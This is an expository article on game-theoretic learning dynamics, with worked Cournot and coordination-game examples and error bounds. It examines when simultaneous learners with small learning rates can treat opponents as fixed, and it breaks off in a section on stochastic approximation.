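# Small learning rates in games: when players who learn at the same time can treat each other as fixed

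## Games, best responses and learning rates

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Its central idea is equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own behavior. The theory of learning in games studies how players could reach or fail to reach equilibrium by adjusting what they do over many rounds. The rules for these adjustments usually contain a learning rate, written η (the Greek letter eta), which sets how much a player changes their behavior in one round.

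A player in a game has to learn about opponents who are also adjusting. If all the players have small learning rates, each opponent's strategy changes little from one round to the next, so a player who treats the opponents as fixed makes only a small mistake.

Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory*, use the morning rush hour to explain why learning matters. Traffic is in equilibrium when no commuter can save time by switching routes. Fudenberg and Levine point out that commuters reach this equilibrium by trial and error, because they could not possibly get there by reasoning about what millions of other drivers will rationally do. In laboratory games, too, opening choices seldom resemble an equilibrium, but in many games play drifts towards one as people repeat the game and see the results.

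### The basic definitions

A *game* consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on the strategies everyone chooses. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins a penny from Column if the coins match and loses one if they differ.

A *mixed strategy* is a choice of probabilities, such as showing heads 60% of the time. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff when the other players' strategies stay fixed. If Column shows heads 60% of the time, Row's best response is to show heads every time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time. It is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's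 gain is the other's loss.

In a *potential game* the players' incentives fit together much better. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interbank Lending Games*, give the standard definition of the exact kind. There is a single function Φ, the potential, such that whenever one player k switches from strategy s to strategy s′ and the others stay put,

Φ(s′, others) − Φ(s, others) = payoff of k at (s′, others) − payoff of k at (s, others).

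The simplest example is a team game, in which all players receive the same payoff and that payoff is the potential. In Tong and colleagues' less obvious example, banks with spare cash decide how much to lend to each borrower, and the interest rate a borrower pays falls linearly as the banks lend that borrower more. The banks compete, but one function still tracks every bank's gain from changing its own lending. That function has a single peak, which is the game's only equilibrium.

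A potential measures what a player gains from moving alone, while the others stay fixed. Those gains need not add up when several players move at once.

### Two learning rules

In *unilateral learning*, one player improves its strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. In *simultaneous learning*, every player updates in the same round, based on the strategies the others had before that round. In both cases, most papers use one of two update rules.

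*Partial best response* moves a player some fraction of the way towards its best response:

new strategy = (1 − η) × old strategy + η × best response.

With η = 1 the player moves all the way to its best response, and with η = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way. Suppose Row shows heads half the time and Column shows heads 60% of the time. Row's best response is to show heads every time, so at η = 0.1 Row moves from 50% heads to 55%.

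The awkward part is that Row would make exactly the same move if Column showed heads 51% of the time, and would go down to 45% if Column's figure were 49%. The target leaps from one extreme to the other on a tiny change in Column's play. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, therefore work with a *smoothed best response*: the player maximises its payoff minus a penalty of size β, and the penalty makes the answer vary continuously. With the most common penalty, based on entropy, a player choosing between two actions picks heads with probability

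1 / (1 + exp(−d/β)),

where d is the payoff advantage of heads over tails. At β = 0.1, Row's target is now about 60% heads when Column is at 51%, and about 40% when Column is at 49%. The cost of smoothing is some accuracy. If play settles, it settles at a *smoothed equilibrium*, which is only approximately a Nash equilibrium, though the approximation improves as β shrinks.

*Gradient ascent* uses the slope of the player's own payoff, that is, how fast the payoff rises as the player changes its own strategy with everyone else's fixed:

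new strategy = old strategy + η × slope of own payoff.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, study this rule for two players with two actions each. In matching pennies, Row's slope is 4q − 2, where q is Column's probability of heads. A weaker incentive produces a smaller step, so at η = 0.1 Row moves from 50% to 54% heads when Column is at 60%, but only to 50.4% when Column is at 51%. Probabilities must stay between zero and one, so Singh and colleagues drop any part of a step that would cross either limit. The rule extends to any number of players. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) stacks all the players' slopes into one vector, the simultaneous gradient, and everyone moves along it together.

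The learning rate η has a slightly different meaning in the two rules. In partial best response, it is a fraction and cannot sensibly exceed one. In gradient ascent, it is a multiplier with no natural upper limit, and its meaning depends on the units of payoff. Doubling every payoff doubles each gradient step but does not change the exact best response. Whether a learning rate of 0.1 is small therefore depends on both the rule and the game.

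Both rules are examples of what So and Ma call uncoupled learning. A player knows its own payoffs and can see past strategies, but its rule cannot depend on the other players' payoffs or on how they learn.

### Two firms that answer each other

The oldest example of this is from 1838, in Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. Cournot imagined two owners of identical springs who sell water in the same market. The more they sell in total, the lower the price. Each owner controls only his own output, so he picks the quantity that is best given what the other is selling. The other then adjusts his own quantity, the first responds, and so on. Cournot argued that these reactions lead back to equilibrium after any disturbance, "constantly declining in amplitude".

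Suppose, for example, that the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm selling q₁ against a rival selling q₂ earns q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response is 6 − q₂/2. Each firm is best responding to the other only when both sell 4, at a price of 4 and a profit of 16 apiece. The table gives the output of firm 1 and then firm 2, with both starting from zero.

| Step | Taking turns, full response | Simultaneous, η = 1 | Simultaneous, η = 0.1 |
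|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 6 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| 2 | 6, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.11, 1.11 |
| 3 | 4.5, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.54, 1.54 |
| 4 | 4.5, 3.75 | 3.75, 3.75 | 1.91, 1.91 |
| 5 | 4.125, 3.75 | 4.125, 4.125 | 2.23, 2.23 |

When the firms take turns, the firm that moves is right about how much its rival is selling at that moment. Firm 1 sells 6 expecting a profit of 36, and it earns 36 until firm 2 responds.

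When both firms respond fully in the same round, each sells 6 expecting a profit of 36, but the price falls to zero and each earns nothing. Each then cuts back to 3, expecting a profit of 9 because it thinks its rival will keep selling 6. Since both cut back, each earns 18. The firms overshoot the equilibrium together, first selling too much and then too little. Here the swings halve every round, so the firms still reach equilibrium, but with four or more such firms the swings would grow.

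At η = 0.1, both firms rise towards 4 without overshooting, and the gap shrinks by 15% each round. Gradient ascent would give the same kind of path, because in this game the slope of a firm's profit is twice the distance to its best response. A gradient step with rate 0.05 is therefore the same as a partial best response with rate 0.1.

Cournot's game is also a potential game. With these numbers the potential is 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂, whose slope in each firm's output equals the slope of that firm's profit. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives a looser version for demand curves of other shapes and any constant unit cost, which is the product of all the firms' outputs and the profit margin. When one firm changes its output, this product moves in the same direction as that firm's profit, though not necessarily by the same amount. Economists call such a function an ordinal potential.

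The banks in Tong and colleagues' model are much like Cournot's firms, since each loan lowers the rate that all lenders earn from that borrower. As in the table, play converges to the equilibrium when one bank at a time makes its best response, but when all banks move at once, the proof of convergence assumes that they take gradient steps.

### The objection that the rival never stands still

Each firm in the simultaneous columns acts as if its rival will repeat last round's output, but the rival changes its output in every round before equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine raised this objection to Cournot's process in their 1998 book, *The Theory of Learning in Games*. They questioned why a firm would keep assuming that its rival is fixed after seeing that assumption fail repeatedly.

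The same trouble affects *fictitious play*, a rule by which each player best-responds to the opponent's average past behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) write in *Learning and Equilibrium* that players who use it have "the wrong model of the world" unless they happen to start at a steady state. They describe a game in which two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both players start with the same slight lean in their beliefs, they both choose A, then both choose B, and keep alternating forever. Each player's long-run average is half A and half B, which is the game's mixed equilibrium. But they earn 0 in every round, whereas playing that equilibrium would earn each of them one half on average.

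The learners in this example change their beliefs by smaller and smaller amounts, because each new observation counts for less than the one before, but their actions still switch from one extreme to the other. A player can treat a slow learner as nearly fixed only if the learner's *play* changes slowly, which a small η guarantees in either of the two rules above.

With a small learning rate, the firm is still wrong to believe that its rival's output is fixed. At η = 0.1, the rival's output changes by 0.6 in the first round instead of 6. Fudenberg and Levine allow that a fixed opponent is a reasonable first hypothesis in many situations, but they don't expect players to keep it when it obviously fails, as with rapid cycles like the one above. So small steps can be defended only on the grounds that the error is too small to matter.

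### Who is moving when η is small

The formula for partial best response can be read in two ways. In one, η describes a single player who moves cautiously. The firm knows that its best response is 6 but produces only 0.6, perhaps because changing output quickly is expensive or because it does not trust its latest information.

On the other reading, the "player" is a large population, and η is the share of its members who reconsider in a given round. Suppose one commuter in twenty rethinks the route each morning and takes whichever road is now fastest, while the other nineteen repeat yesterday's route. The new traffic pattern is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the best response, which is the partial best response formula with η = 0.05. Each commuter who switches does so completely, so the change is gradual only for the population as a whole. If every commuter reconsidered on the same morning,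 η would be 1, and they would all move to the side streets that had been fastest and jam them.

This reading is standard in evolutionary game theory. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) derives the best-reply dynamics by assuming that in each short interval a fraction of the population switches, "rationally, but myopically", to a best reply to the current state. *Evolutionary games on graphs* writes these dynamics in continuous time as ρ′ = BR(ρ) − ρ, where ρ is the population's state and BR(ρ) is the best response to it. The population always moves towards its current best response, at a speed equal to its distance from that response.

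Since the arithmetic is identical, authors can switch between the two readings without much notice, but the justification carries over less easily. In defence of short-sighted behaviour, So and Ma argue that one member of a large population has a vanishingly small effect on where the population goes, and so may as well choose whatever gives the highest payoff now. That argument does not apply to one of two firms in a market, however small the firm's steps are.

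### Three questions to keep apart

*Is joint learning close to one-at-a-time learning?* Treating the other players as fixed is an accurate approximation if what happens when everybody moves is close to what each player would have found had the others stayed put. It is clearly inaccurate for Cournot's firms at η = 1, where each firm expects to earn 36 in the first round and earns nothing. The firms still reach equilibrium, so players can do so even when the approximation is bad.

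Players who learn at the same time may never settle at an equilibrium, even when their steps are very small. Singh and colleagues analyse gradient ascent in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the error from moving together disappears. In matching pennies, the standard example, the two players' strategies still circle the half-and-half equilibrium and never reach it. Singh and colleagues prove that in two-player, two-action games the average payoffs do converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, and that if the strategies themselves converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. For games in general, *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* finds no reason to expect the simultaneous gradient to be the gradient of any single function, and so no reason to expect that following it leads to a resting point. Potential games are the exception, because they do have such a function.

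Cournot saw that a player can lose by ignoring its influence on others. If his two owners split the monopoly output in the example above, each sells 3 and earns 18, compared with 16 in equilibrium. One owner can then raise output to 4.5 and earn 20.25, but only until the other responds. Cournot wrote that such a producer "will soon be punished for his mistake", because the rival's reaction hurts him, and that further reactions move the pair away from the monopoly output. Each step is a best response to a rival whom the mover takes as fixed, but together the steps leave both owners poorer.

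Small steps would slow the decline without changing where it ends. A player's situation can justify ignoring its influence, for example if the player is impatient or its rival is locked into its current choice. Fudenberg and Levine describe strangers paired at random from a large population. A player there is unlikely to meet the same opponent again for a long time, or even to meet anyone who has played someone who played that opponent, so giving up payoff today to change how an opponent plays later mostly benefits other people.

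## What the other players' moves change in one round

Two players each choose A or B at the same time, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Player 1 plays A with probability p = 0.9, and player 2 plays A with probability q = 0.2. They match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so each earns 0.26 on average.

Player 1's best response is B because player 2 mostly plays B, and player 2's best response is A because player 1 mostly plays A. If both switch completely, player 1 plays B, player 2 plays A, and each earns nothing. If they instead use partial best response with η = 0.1, p falls to 0.81, q rises to 0.28, and each earns 0.3636.

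In both cases, the players acted on the same information, which was out of date by the end of the round. Acting on it did much less harm when the steps were small. To see why, it helps to separate the effect of an opponent's move on a player's payoff from its effect on the player's incentives.

### Payoffs and incentives

Suppose that in one round a player moves by ηa and its opponent moves by ηb. In partial best response, a is the full distance to the player's best response. In gradient ascent, it is the slope of the player's payoff. Let g be that slope, let h be the slope of the same player's payoff in the *opponent's* strategy, and let c be the rate at which g changes as the opponent moves. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function from its slopes and curvatures at one point, then gives

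change in the player's payoff = ηag + ηbh + η²abc + other terms of order η² or smaller.

The first term is what the player gains from its own move, and the second is what it gains or loses from the opponent's. Both are of order η, so they shrink together as η gets smaller, and the opponent's move still matters about as much as the player's own. In the matching game at η = 0.1, player 1 gains 0.054 from its own move and 0.064 from player 2's. At η = 0.01, it gains 0.0054 and 0.0064.

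The other players' moves can also leave a player worse off, even when the player's own step is an improvement. In matching pennies, suppose that Row shows heads 90% of the time, Column shows heads 20% of the time, and both take a gradient step with η = 0.01. Row's step raises Row's payoff by 0.0144, but Column's lowers it by 0.0256, so Row ends the round about 0.01 worse off.

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has the same problem. A single learner that limits how far it moves in one update can guarantee a minimum improvement in its payoff, less a penalty of about α², where α measures the size of the move. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) shows that this guarantee fails when all the learners update at once. The guarantee that replaces it has a penalty about four times as large.

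A player choosing its own move can still ignore the second term, because ηbh is the same whatever the player does this round. Its choice depends on g, the slope of its own payoff. The opponent's move also changes that slope, from g to about g + ηbc. In the matching game, player 1's slope is 2q − 1, so it goes from −0.6 to −0.44 when q rises from 0.2 to 0.28. Player 1 still has an incentive to move towards B, but it is over a quarter weaker.

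The change in incentive is of order η, so it isn't negligible either. But the incentive affects the player's move only through a step of size η, so the move changes by order η². With gradient ascent at η = 0.1, player 1 moves by −0.06 using the old slope and would have moved by −0.044 using the new one. The difference is 0.016, or η²bc. At η = 0.01 the difference is 0.00016, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller.

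The quantity that becomes negligible at small learning rates, then, is the error in the player's own step, and only relative to the size of that step. At η = 0.1, the error of 0.016 is 27% of player 1's step, which is a lot. At η = 0.01, the error is under 3% of the step.

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, also find an error of order η², but they compare one round of simultaneous gradient steps with an ideal in which both players update continuously, so that neither ever has old information. They divide the error into "self terms", which come from a player's own movement, and "interaction terms", which also involve the other player's update. In the matching game, a player's slope depends only on the other player's strategy, so the entire error is interaction. At η = 0.1, the simultaneous step takes player 1 to 0.840, while continuous updating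 would take it to 0.848. This one-round result does not establish whether such differences stay small over hundreds of rounds.

### Adding up the gains in a potential game

The matching game is a potential game, with the players' common payoff as the potential Φ. In any two-player potential game, the change in Φ when both players move is

player 1's gain from moving alone + player 2's gain from moving alone + interaction,

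where

interaction = Φ(both moved) − Φ(only 1 moved) − Φ(only 2 moved) + Φ(neither moved).

This is exact for steps of any size. The first two terms are ordinary unilateral gains, which the potential records by definition, and the interaction is whatever is left over. In the matching game it equals 2 × (change in p) × (change in q). Under partial best response from the starting point above, p changes by −0.9η and q by 0.8η, which gives these figures:

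| | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's gain from moving alone | 0.0054 | 0.054 | 0.54 |
| Player 2's gain from moving alone | 0.0064 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| Interaction | −0.000144 | −0.0144 | −1.44 |
| Joint gain | 0.011656 | 0.1036 | −0.26 |

The interaction is the same error as before, measured in payoff. Player 1's move of −0.09 would add 0.054 to the payoff at its old slope of −0.6, but adds only 0.0396 at the new slope of −0.44, a difference of 0.0144. At η = 1, each player's move would have been a large improvement if the other had stayed put, but together the moves eliminate the players' entire payoff.

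For a general η, the joint gain in this round is 1.18η − 1.44η². It is positive for η between 0 and about 0.82 and largest at about 0.41, so the steps don't have to be tiny for the joint gain to be positive in this particular round.

Moving together can also help. If the players start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, both want to move towards A. At η = 0.1, their separate gains are 0.016 and 0.006, and the interaction adds 0.0024.

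With more than two players, every pair contributes an interaction. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, prove this for games in which the players' actions also affect what situation they face next. They ask what two players' independent changes add up to, and answer with the same split into separate gains and cross terms. Each player's move is at most of order η, so each pair's cross term is at most of order η². Summing over the pairs, Ding and colleagues show that interactions can lower the potential by no more than

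4η²A²N² / (1 − γ)⁵,

where N is the number of players, A is the number of actions each one has, and γ is the weight on future rewards.

That bound stays the same size even when the players are close to equilibrium and have little left to gain, so it can't rule out a small fall in the potential. Ding and colleagues therefore give a second bound, which compares the interactions with the squares of the players' actual moves. Under their update rule, players take smaller steps as their incentives weaken, and the interactions shrink along with the gains. If η is small enough, the potential rises in every round in which anyone moves.

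### Gradient steps and the 2/L condition

The same result is easier to show for ordinary gradient ascent. In a potential game, each player's payoff and the potential have the same slope in that player's strategy, as Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) note in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*. If all the players take gradient steps with the same learning rate, their combined move is therefore one gradient step up the potential, even if they don't know the potential exists.

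Let S be the sum of the squares of all the slopes. To first order, the step raises the potential by ηS. Curvature can reduce this by at most half of L times the squared length of the step, where L is the largest curvature of the potential in any direction. The squared length is η²S, so

increase in the potential ≥ ηS(1 − ηL/2).

The right-hand side is positive whenever η is between zero and 2/L and at least one slope isn't zero. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) states this standard result for a neural network's loss, which gradient descent is meant to reduce. A potential plays the role of that loss with its sign flipped.

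In the matching game, L is 2, so the potential rises at any learning rate below 1. At the starting point the slopes are −0.6 and 0.8, and their squares add up to 1. The formula therefore guarantees a rise of at least 0.09 at η = 0.1, and the actual rise is 0.0904. The potential also rises at η = 0.9, where the players go from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.36, 0.92), then to (1, 0.668), and reach (1, 1) in the third round. When a step would take a probability above 1, the players stop at 1, as in the rule that Singh and colleagues use. This doesn't affect the 2/L condition.

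Many papers instead require a learning rate of at most 1/L. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), for example, does so for a method related to gradient ascent, with an L that grows with the number of players. The guaranteed rise, ηS(1 − ηL/2), is largest at 1/L, so someone relying only on the guarantee has little reason to go higher.

In a game that is only roughly a potential game, one function tracks each player's gain from moving alone to within an error α. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies such games on networks where the players' influence on each other is not quite mutual. When players take turns, a player switches to its best response only if it would gain more than α plus a small margin. This rule uses no learning rate, and the function rises by at least the margin at every switch.

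When all players take gradient steps at once, the learning rate needs a cap, and each player also stays still when its slope is small. Otherwise, a player with a weak incentive might move the shared function the wrong way. With both precautions, play reaches an approximate equilibrium, where no player could gain more than 2α by changing its strategy.

### Following the matching game to the end

The 2/L condition doesn't cover partial best response, because the steps players take under that rule don't shrink as incentives weaken. Near the point where both players are indifferent, the separate gains become tiny while the interaction stays at about η²/2.

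This makes a large difference to where the players end up. The table gives p and then q when both use partial best response.

| Round | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.200 | 0.900, 0.200 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.810, 0.280 | 0.720, 0.360 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.729, 0.352 | 0.576, 0.488 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.656, 0.417 | 0.461, 0.590 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0.590, 0.475 | 0.569, 0.472 | 1, 0 |
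| 5 | 0.531, 0.528 | 0.455, 0.578 | 0, 1 |
| 6 | 0.578, 0.575 | 0.564, 0.462 | 1, 0 |

At η = 0.1, player 2's probability of playing A rises above one half in round 5, while player 1's is still above one half. From then on, A is the best response for both, and they settle at (A, A).

At η = 1 they miscoordinate forever. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) constructs a similar cycle with many players, who divide a limited budget among proposals to their neighbours. The proposals always converge when players best-respond one at a time, but when all the players respond at once, the proposals can stay mismatched and repeat every two rounds.

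At η = 0.2, the players' payoff rises from 0.26 to 0.44 in the first round and to almost 0.50 in the second. But in round 3, both players cross one half in opposite directions and then have to turn back. They end up alternating between 4/9 and 5/9, with one at 4/9 whenever the other is at 5/9. In each of these rounds, either player would gain 1/81 by moving alone, but the interaction of −2/81 exactly cancels the two gains, and the potential never rises again.

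So the players have to avoid crossing one half together. Until one of them crosses, their probabilities after t rounds are

p = 0.9 × (1 − η)ᵗ and q = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − η)ᵗ.

Player 2 is above one half once (1 − η)ᵗ falls below 5/8, and Player 1 stays above one half as long as (1 − η)ᵗ is greater than 5/9. If (1 − η)ᵗ lands between these two values in any round, both players want A from then on. Each round multiplies (1 − η)ᵗ by 1 − η, and 5/9 is 8/9 of 5/8, so it can't skip this range if 1 − η is greater than 8/9. Any learning rate below 1/9, or about 0.11, therefore takes the players to (A, A) from this start.

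At learning rates above 1/9, the outcome depends on where each round happens to leave the players. Rates of 0.12 and 0.15 work, while 0.14 and 0.2 don't. At 0.4, both players are above one half after a single round. Testing only one or two large learning rates could easily give the wrong impression of what happens at others.

The limit also depends on where the players start. If player 1 begins above one half, player 2 begins below it, and p + q is greater than 1, the same argument shows that any learning rate below (p + q − 1)/p is safe. If p + q is less than 1, a symmetric argument shows that they reach (B, B). The safe range shrinks to nothing as p + q approaches 1.

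When the two probabilities add up to exactly 1, no learning rate gets the players to coordinate on A or B. If they start at 0.9 and 0.1, for example, q is always 1 − p, so they cross one half in the same round. At η = 0.1 they end up alternating between about 0.474 and 0.526. With smaller steps they stay closer to one half, which is the game's mixed equilibrium. Gradient ascent has the same exception, since it also keeps the sum at 1.

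Such a start is very unusual. In *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) analyse a version of the game in which the players earn 1 for matching on A and 2 for matching on B. When the players move continuously towards their best responses, play reaches the mixed equilibrium only from starts along a single curve. They also prove that in almost every potential game, almost every start leads to an equilibrium in which nobody mixes. A fixed learning rate widens the curve into a band of bad starts. The start at 0.9 and 0.2 lies inside that band at η = 0.2 but outside it at η = 0.1.

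### Where the best response jumps

The argument from incentives relies on the assumption that a small change in the opponent's play changes the player's own play only slightly. This assumption fails for an exact best response, which jumps when the player is indifferent between actions, as in matching pennies. Swenson and colleagues point out that these jumps rule out the usual linear approximation of the dynamics near a mixed equilibrium.

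The η = 0.1 column above shows the jump. In round 4, player 1 sees that player 2 plays A with probability 0.475, so it aims for B and lowers its own probability of A from 0.590 to 0.531. If it had known that player 2 was about to reach 0.528, it would have aimed for A and moved to 0.631. The error in its step is 0.1, which is of order η rather than η².

The mistake lowers player 1's immediate payoff by only about 0.0055, because the player's incentive is close to zero near indifference. The payoff error is still of order η². But the mistake can decide which side of one half the player is on in the next round, and at η = 0.2 that is enough to keep the players from ever coordinating.

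Smoothing the best response makes the original argument work again. With an entropy penalty of size β, player 1's target in this game changes by at most 1/(2β) times the change in q. Since q changes by at most η in a round, the error in player 1's step is at most η²/(2β), so the learning rate has to be small compared with β, not just compared with 1. With β = 0.1, the bound at η = 0.1 is 0.05, only a modest improvement on the exact best response. At η = 0.01 it is 0.0005, compared with 0.01 for the exact best response.

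### What the argument assumes

Payoffs have to be smooth. They always are in a game with a finite number of actions, because expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities. In other games, smoothness may fail at particular points. In the Cournot game, for example, the firms' payoffs have a kink where total output reaches 12 and the price hits zero, and an expansion around a point on one side of the kink can't be relied on to approximate payoffs on the other.

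Each step must also be no larger than some fixed multiple of η. Partial best response always meets this condition because no probability can move by more than η in a round. Gradient ascent meets it if the slopes are bounded. Some popular rules, such as regret matching⁺, have no learning rate to reduce. In regret matching⁺, a player keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done with that action, resets negative totals to zero, and plays each action in proportion to its total. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that players using this rule can "grossly overshoot" even when they start close to an equilibrium.

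The learning rule still provably reaches approximate equilibria in potential games. While the players are away from equilibrium, their totals keep growing. Once the totals are large, one more round changes the proportions only slightly, so the players take small steps even though no one chose a small learning rate. From then on, simultaneous updates raise the potential.

Finally, a player must have few opponents, or opponents who affect its incentives only weakly. The changes that each opponent causes in a player's incentives add up, so ten opponents who move the same way can shift them ten times as far as one.

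How strongly players affect each other can matter much more than how many move at once. Bradley, Kyrola and colleagues found this in a setting without players in *Parallel Coordinate Descent for L1-Regularized Loss Minimization* (2011). Their algorithm fits a statistical model by adjusting several of its weights in parallel, each as if the others were fixed. They split the result of a round into "sequential progress", the sum of the separate improvements, and "interference", which arises only between weights on correlated features of the data.

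Bradley and colleagues kept the steps at full size and calculated how many weights could safely move at once. The limit was 158 for an image dataset with 1,024 weights and weak correlations, but only 3 for another with 4,096 weights and strong correlations. In simulations, the speedup was nearly proportional to the number of parallel updates up to roughly these limits, and the algorithm diverged when the number went slightly higher.

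## From one round to a whole learning path

In the matching game, one round of simultaneous gradient steps at η = 0.1 takes player 1 to 0.840, while continuous updating would take it to 0.848. After ten rounds the figures are 0.847 and 0.917, so the gap is about nine times as large.

With a learning rate ten times smaller, the error in each round is about a hundred times smaller, but the players need ten times as many rounds to get equally far. The total error is therefore about a tenth as large. More generally, with learning rate η, a fixed stretch of learning of length T takes T/η rounds. Each round adds an error of order η², so the total error is of order η.

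This count leaves out the effect of early errors on later steps. An early error puts the players in a slightly different place, where their incentives are different.

### How the errors add up

Put all the players' strategies into one vector x. Both learning rules then have the form

new x = x + ηF(x),

where F is the update direction. In gradient ascent F is the vector of slopes, and in partial best response it is the best response minus the current strategy. If time s advances by η in each round, then as η goes to zero the players' path approaches the solution of

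dx/ds = F(x).

This is the *limiting differential equation*. Each round of learning is one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation on a computer, and numerical analysts have long known how its errors accumulate. *Numerical Solution of Differential Equations I* (Süli, 2020) gives the standard proof.

The proof needs two constants. M is the largest second derivative of the limiting path, which measures how quickly the path bends or changes speed. A single step that starts on the path misses it by at most ½η²M. L is the Lipschitz constant of F, which means that the update directions at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. (In the previous section, L was the largest curvature of the potential. For gradient steps in a potential game, the two are the same number.)

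Suppose that the players are a distance e from the limiting path. One round later, the distance is at most

(1 + ηL)e + ½η²M.

The factor 1 + ηL is the effect of earlier errors on later steps, and the second term is the new error. Repeating this for T/η rounds from a start on the path gives

distance from the limiting path ≤ (ηM/2L)(e^(LT) − 1).

For M = L = 1 and T = 3, the bound is 0.95 at η = 0.1 and 0.095 at η = 0.01. Without amplification, the errors would add up to at most 0.15 and 0.015. The bound is proportional to η, as in the simple count, but amplification makes it more than six times larger. A bound of 0.95 is nearly useless for a probability, since probabilities only range from 0 to 1.

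Süli also rearranges the bound to find a step size that guarantees a chosen accuracy. To guarantee that the players stay within 0.01 of the path in the same example, η has to be about 0.001, so they need nearly 2,900 rounds. If T is 6 instead of 3, η has to be 21 times smaller and the players need about 120,000 rounds.

The true error is often much smaller than the bound, because the bound assumes that every error grows as fast as possible. In the matching game, with L = 2, the bound at T = 1 and η = 0.1 is 0.34, while the actual distance is 0.086. The gap between the bound and the true error is larger when play approaches a stable equilibrium, because old errors then die out. When Cournot's two firms start from zero and use partial best response at η = 0.1, each gets at most 0.12 units ahead of the limiting path. This lead peaks in round 6 and then shrinks as both paths approach 4. By T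 = 3 the bound is about 38 units, in a market where the price reaches zero at 12.

The bound is especially loose for smoothed best responses. Smoothing gives F a Lipschitz constant, but in the matching game with β = 0.1 that constant is 6. So at T = 3 the bound contains e^18, or about 66 million.

### Taking turns leads to the same limit

The players of the matching game could instead take turns within each round. Player 1 takes its gradient step first, and player 2 then takes its step in response to player 1's new strategy. Player 2's step differs by order η² from the one it would take if both players moved at once, so the same argument applies with a larger M. Both ways of updating stay within order η of the same limiting path, and therefore within order η of each other.

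The table gives p and q at time 1, starting from 0.9 and 0.2.

| | η = 0.1, after 10 rounds | η = 0.01, after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.847, 0.772 | 0.909, 0.816 |
| Taking turns, player 1 first | 0.777, 0.706 | 0.902, 0.811 |
| Limiting differential equation | 0.917, 0.822 | 0.917, 0.822 |

Both errors shrink about tenfold, as expected. Taking turns is less accurate, even though it gives player 2 fresher information. Player 2 sees that player 1 has already moved towards B, so it takes a smaller step towards A. The players therefore start closer to p + q = 1, the line dividing the two outcomes, and take longer to get away from it.

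The agreement holds only over a fixed stretch of time. If the players start at 0.9 and 0.13 with η = 0.1, simultaneous learning takes them to (A, A) in 20 rounds. If they take turns instead, with player 1 first, they are at 0.29 and 0.25 after 20 rounds and heading to (B, B). At η = 0.01, both ways of updating lead to (A, A). So for any T, some learning rate is small enough to keep the two paths close, but one that is small enough for T = 1 may be far too large for T = 2. In zero-sum games, the small differences can also build up and make the players spiral away from equilibrium.

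### When the best response jumps

An exact best response has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps where a player is indifferent. The usual remedy is a *differential inclusion*, which allows a set of directions at each point instead of just one:

dx/ds ∈ BR(x) − x,

where BR(x) contains every best response, including mixtures when several actions are equally good. Away from indifference there is only one best response, and the inclusion is an ordinary differential equation.

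Paths with very small steps still come close to solutions of the inclusion, but one starting point can have several solutions. For example, if the players of the matching game start at 0.9 and 0.1 and use partial best response, they head straight for the point where both probabilities are one half and reach it at time 0.59. From there, a solution can stay forever or leave for either (A, A) or (B, B).

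Which of these happens depends on the order of moves. If the players update simultaneously, they stay close to one half, as before. If they take turns and player 1 goes first, player 1 drops below one half while player 2 is still below it, so both now want B. If player 2 goes first, both end up wanting A. Apart from exact ties, this is true however small η is. So from this start, simultaneous and turn-taking learners don't share a single limit, even over a short horizon. Swenson and colleagues showed that such starts are very rare in potential games, so in those games the inclusion usually picks out one path.

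### Noisy payoffs and shrinking steps

So far the players have known each other's exact probabilities. Real players usually see only which actions their opponents took, or only their own payoff, and both depend partly on chance. The update becomes

new x = x + λₙ(F(x) + noise),

where λₙ is the learning rate in round n. The accumulation bound no longer works as it stands, because a single round's noise adds an error of order λₙ, which is as large as the step itself.

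What saves the approximation is that noise tends to cancel. If it averages zero given everything that has happened so far, the variances of the separate disturbances add up, and each is proportional to the square of the learning rate. This is the basis of *stochastic approximation*, the theory of noisy updates with shrinking steps. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, apply it to learning in games. Their learning rates satisfy two conditions:

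λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + … = ∞ and λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + … < ∞.

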